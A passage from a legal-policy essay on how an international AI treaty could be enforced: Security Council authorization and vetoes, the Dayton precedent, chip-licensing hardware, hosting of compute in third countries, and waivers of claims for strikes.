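The veto is a larger problem if the United States or China is the target. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. Either government could therefore veto action against itself. Drafters could ask both to promise not to, but a veto in breach of the promise would still count. The other parties could complain about the breach but would have no authority to use force.

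The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a better solution, at least for sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, a state in the agreement could notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, but it could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China called the step invalid. The Council could attach similar default sanctions to an AI treaty, and they would apply even to a permanent member. But the United States and China would have to vote for the arrangement first, and the secret training run in the Norvia example would finish in less than thirty days.

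### Dayton and Resolution 1031

The 1995 peace agreement for Bosnia and Herzegovina combines a treaty clause on force with a Council resolution. Negotiators settled it in Dayton, Ohio, and the parties signed it in Paris on 14 December. Its military terms are in Annex 1A, the *Agreement on the Military Aspects of the Peace Settlement*. The Office of the High Representative, which oversees the civilian side of the peace, publishes the text. The Republic of Bosnia and Herzegovina signed the annex with its two constituent entities, the Federation and Republika Srpska.

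The parties authorized a NATO-led Implementation Force (IFOR) to use "necessary force" to make them comply. The annex lists many of the violations that could be met with force, such as leaving troops in the four-kilometre zone between the armies after thirty days, blocking roads or refusing an inspection. The parties also had to shut down their air defence radars within 72 hours and could not use them again without the IFOR commander's permission. The equivalent in the bombing case would be agreeing in advance to leave the country's air defences switched off.

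Alongside these precise terms, the annex gives the acting side very broad powers. The commander could do whatever he judged necessary, including using military force, without any party's permission. He could order forces out of any location if he considered them a potential threat, and he had the final say in the country on what the annex meant. NATO's council could add to the force's duties, and one legal argument for the force's power to arrest war crimes suspects relies on a directive the council issued on 16 December 1995. Gaja's objection to general consent would apply strongly to such terms if consent were their only basis.

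Besides consenting to the force, the parties used the annex to invite the Security Council to authorize it under Chapter VII. The Council did so the day after the signing, and the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Authorizes Multinational Military Implementation Force to Ensure Compliance* (1995) reports the vote. In Resolution 1031 (*Bosnia and Herzegovina, U.N. Doc. S/RES/1031 (1995)*), the Council found that the situation still threatened international peace. It authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to ensure compliance with the annex and noted that the parties had consented to this. NATO's *Peace support operations in Bosnia and Herzegovina (1995-2004)* traces IFOR's authority to the resolution.

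The resolution made up for weaknesses in the consent. NATO had bombed Bosnian Serb forces a few months before the talks, so a lawyer could question how freely their side had agreed. Two of the three signatories were also not states. Neither point threatened the operation, because the Council can authorize force without consent. The annex supplied detailed rules that the Council did not have to write itself, and the parties' signatures probably made the vote easier. When troops of IFOR's successor seized Bosnian Serb television transmitters in October 1997 over the protests of hard-line Bosnian Serb leaders, the legality of the seizure did not depend on whether those leaders could withdraw consent.

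The weak point of this design is renewal, because a permanent member can end the authorization by voting against it. Resolution 1031 required the Council to review its authorization after a year. The European Union took over the military role from NATO in 2004, and the Council still renews the authorization for twelve months at a time. It did so unanimously in October 2025, as the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2795 (2025), Security Council Renews Mandate* (2025) records, and again in a later vote that Mondo's *SB UN o BiH* reports. Just Security's *U.N. Extension of EU Troops in Bosnia Obscures Fissures Reflected in Debate* (2025) describes the 2025 renewal as a relief, because Russia is an ally of the Bosnian Serb separatist leader Milorad Dodik. Russia voted for both renewals, but at the later session its ambassador said that the mission should stay within strictly agreed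 limits.

The Democratization Policy Council's *EUFOR/NATO HQ Mandate in Jeopardy* warned of a Russian veto and urged NATO to take over, on its own reading of Annex 1A, if one came. That would test whether the consent the parties gave at Dayton is enough by itself. NATO could argue that the annex has no end date and no withdrawal clause. Opponents could answer that the parties welcomed a force for "approximately one year" and invited the Council to authorize it, so they never agreed to a force that stayed for decades without the Council. If Bosnia's state authorities asked NATO to stay, their present consent would settle the matter, so the 1995 text would be decisive only if they refused or could not agree.

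An AI treaty could follow the same pattern. The parties would define the forbidden facilities and the permitted operations, and the Council would authorize force within those terms. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the Council treated a general danger, the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state groups, as a threat to peace and acted under Chapter VII, but it did not authorize force. Authorizing force years ahead against an unnamed state would be a much bigger step. In Resolution 1031, the Council stressed the "unique, extraordinary and complex character" of the situation in Bosnia, which suggests that its members did not want the resolution to become a general model.

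Drafters could avoid the renewal problem by asking for an authorization with no end date, which any permanent member could preserve by vetoing its repeal. The Council is unlikely to grant one after its experience with Iraq. Resolution 678 of 1990 authorized force to free Kuwait and set no end date, and the United States and Britain cited it to justify invading Iraq in 2003. A workable compromise might be an authorization that lasts several years and permits force only after an independent technical body has confirmed a violation. If the United States and China voted for it without exempting themselves, they would consent in advance to force against their own countries, which the Charter never required of them.

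### Control over chips instead of strikes

A different approach is to make bombing unnecessary. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a secure processor that would accompany each AI chip and could check or restrict what the chip does. A protective enclosure would detect tampering. With this hardware, a chip could require a signed digital *operating licence* and would stop working when the licence expired.

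In the simplest mutual shutdown scheme, each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use this mainly as leverage, for example to persuade a leading state to slow down or share its technology. They also suggest the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to keep a chip running, so it would stop only if all of them refused.

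If every bloc must sign, one hostile government can shut down a rival's industry by refusing. If one signature is enough, no government can do that alone, but the United States or China could keep licensing its own chips while breaking the treaty, which would recreate the veto. A middle rule, such as four signatures out of six, would reduce both problems, provided that no bloc controls enough signatures to block the others.

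With a shared *ruleset*, states would not have to decide to punish a particular state. Chips could automatically refuse training runs above the agreed limit, and all the approving states would have to sign any change. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each version expire after perhaps three months, with a majority able to extend it if the states cannot agree on a new one. An objecting government could not cancel the rules by announcement. A state able to make its own chips could leave only gradually, by producing chips without the secure processor, which would give the others time to respond.

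Suppose each of Norvia's hidden chips required a new licence every seven days, and inspectors refused licences for chips they could not find. The chips needed about twelve days to pass the training limit, so the run would stop with at most about three-fifths of the work done. Aarne and Petrie propose something similar for missing chips, since denying them licences would restore confidence even if the loss was innocent.

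### Whether a shutdown counts as force

Most lawyers read "force" in Article 2(4) as armed force. In 1945 the delegates in San Francisco rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures to the ban. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice refused to treat the American trade embargo as a breach of the customary rule against intervention. Refusing to renew a licence resembles an embargo, because the licensing state withholds something without acting inside the target state's systems.

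A command that disables chips in another country is closer to sabotage. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional use of force. Burning out thousands of chips might meet that test. So might stopping computers that run hospitals or a power grid, even by letting a licence expire, if people died as a result. Drafters can reduce the risk by applying licences only to chips used for large training runs and by letting existing services continue. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the hardware always allow small clusters and approved computations, such as running a model the authorities have judged safe.

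The advantage over a strike clause is greatest when the government protests. Even if its protest cancels its consent, the other parties may be able to justify the shutdown as a countermeasure, but they could never justify a bombing that way. Under Article 42 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a breach may injure every party if it radically changes the position of all of them, and the commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example. Article 49 requires countermeasures to be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible. Letting a licence expire meets that requirement because the other states can renew it, but destroying a chip does not. The acting states must normally give notice and offer to negotiate first, although Article 52 allows them to take urgent steps to protect their rights without doing so.

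The parties could also agree to keep the most powerful chips in a third country and use them remotely. The host would cut off any party that cheated. It would be acting on its own territory, so Article 2(4) would hardly apply, and an objecting state could only bring a claim for its property or for breach of the agreement. Iran accepted a version of this in December 2015, when it shipped more than eleven tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia under its nuclear agreement. Iran could still enrich more uranium, but it could not quickly use what it had shipped.

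Hosting fails if the host takes sides, gives in to pressure or is invaded. A host that could read the models on its machines would also hold some of the world's most valuable secrets. Small and medium-sized states might accept these risks for access to computing power they could not otherwise afford. The United States and China, which own most of the chips that matter, probably would not.

### How ready the technology is

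No published assessment suggests that states could rely on this hardware soon. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They were more hopeful about one version of the secure processor, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, wrote that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested. They expected that states could get around devices on or near the chips until research made substantial progress. States need stronger security than commercial buyers do, because the attacker may be another state with its own chip engineers.

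A secure processor is also useful only if its maker has not left a secret way in, so Aarne and Petrie propose joint design, international staff in the factories and detailed testing of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For 2,000 devices, enough to fill Norvia's warehouse, the chance would be about 86 per cent. These odds would worry a state planning to cheat, but they hold only if testing a compromised device reveals that it is compromised.

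Aarne and Petrie also warn that automatic rules could make successful cheating more dangerous. A state that secretly learned to defeat the hardware could race ahead while its rivals' chips still obeyed the limits, and it could block changes to the rules by withholding its signature. They therefore think an agreement based on inspection and verified reports, without automatic restrictions, would probably be more stable. Baker and colleagues recommend that any verification device that can also shut chips down require approval from several parties. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and developing tamper-resistant controls later.

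### A waiver of claims

If drafters cannot make a strike lawful, they can still use a waiver to limit the resulting dispute. The target state promises not to claim compensation or take countermeasures, such as trade restrictions, if another party destroys a forbidden facility in a limited operation. The waiver goes less far than the promise in the draft AI treaty because the target state does not consent to the strike, which remains illegal, and may still defend itself.

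States have often waived claims after a war. In the 1951 peace treaty, Japan gave up all its claims against the Allied powers arising from the Second World War. The Dayton annex waived claims in advance, exempting IFOR from liability for combat damage to civilian and government property. But IFOR was acting with the Council's authority, and a waiver for strikes the Council had not authorized would go further. Article 45 of the Commission's articles lets an injured state waive its own claim, but other states may still object to a serious breach of a peremptory norm.

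A promise not to seek compensation may still conflict with jus cogens. It is easier to defend than an intervention clause because it does not permit the strike, but it lowers the cost of an illegal act in advance. Article 41 also obliges all states to cooperate to end serious breaches of peremptory norms, and a treaty in which every party promised never to react would be hard to reconcile with that duty. A waiver would be more likely to be valid if it covered only the target state's own compensation claims and applied only after an independent body had confirmed both the violation and the limits of the attack.

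Vague wording would be risky for the acting state. Under a clause in the 1955 friendship treaty between Iran and the United States, the treaty did not prevent either side from taking measures necessary to protect its essential security interests. The United States relied on that clause after its navy destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. In 2003 the International Court of Justice interpreted the clause in light of the law on the use of force and held that it did not justify the attacks, though the court rejected Iran's compensation claim on other grounds. A court would probably read a general promise to "accept" protective measures in the same way.

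In return for the waiver, the state using force could agree to pay if it hits the wrong building. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage. A treaty could also set up a claims body for such errors and require a state to pay a deposit before it relies on the waiver.

The waiver does little to deter a violator, because it gives the other parties no right to attack. It also does not bind outsiders, so a foreign company that owned the equipment, or a state outside the treaty whose engineers died, could still press its claims. An ally might refuse to lend its airfields for an operation that everyone admitted was illegal. The waiver's main benefit is to lower the risk that a limited strike would grow into a trade war or a wider conflict.

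### The designs compared

Some of these designs work well together. Licences could stop an ordinary violation without force, the other parties could answer a protest with peaceful countermeasures, and a Council resolution could cover a state that strips the secure processors from its chips. The table shows how each design fares on the four legal questions when the target state's government objects.

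| Design | Advance consent | Jus cogens | Charter | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh consent before each operation | Not needed, because the government must agree at the time | No conflict | No conflict | The government can refuse, or stop the operation once it has begun |
| Referral to the Security Council | Given by joining the UN | No conflict | Compatible, but subject to the veto | Neither an objection nor leaving the treaty limits the Council |
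| Treaty clause with a Council resolution | Defines the operation, but the authority comes from the Council | No conflict while the authorization lasts | Compatible until the authorization lapses | No effect while the authorization lasts |
| Licences, shutdown switches and rulesets | Covers the hardware and its controls, not force | Conflict unlikely unless a shutdown causes harm comparable to an attack | Probably outside Article 2(4), on the same condition | A protest may end consent, but a reversible shutdown may still be a lawful countermeasure |
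| Hardware in a third country | Covers the host's control over access | No conflict | Article 2(4) hardly applies | The host can still cut access, and the state may claim its property |
| Waiver of claims | Does not cover the strike | Doubtful if the strike amounts to aggression | The strike still violates Article 2(4) | Withdrawal ends the promise for the future, but probably not for earlier strikes |
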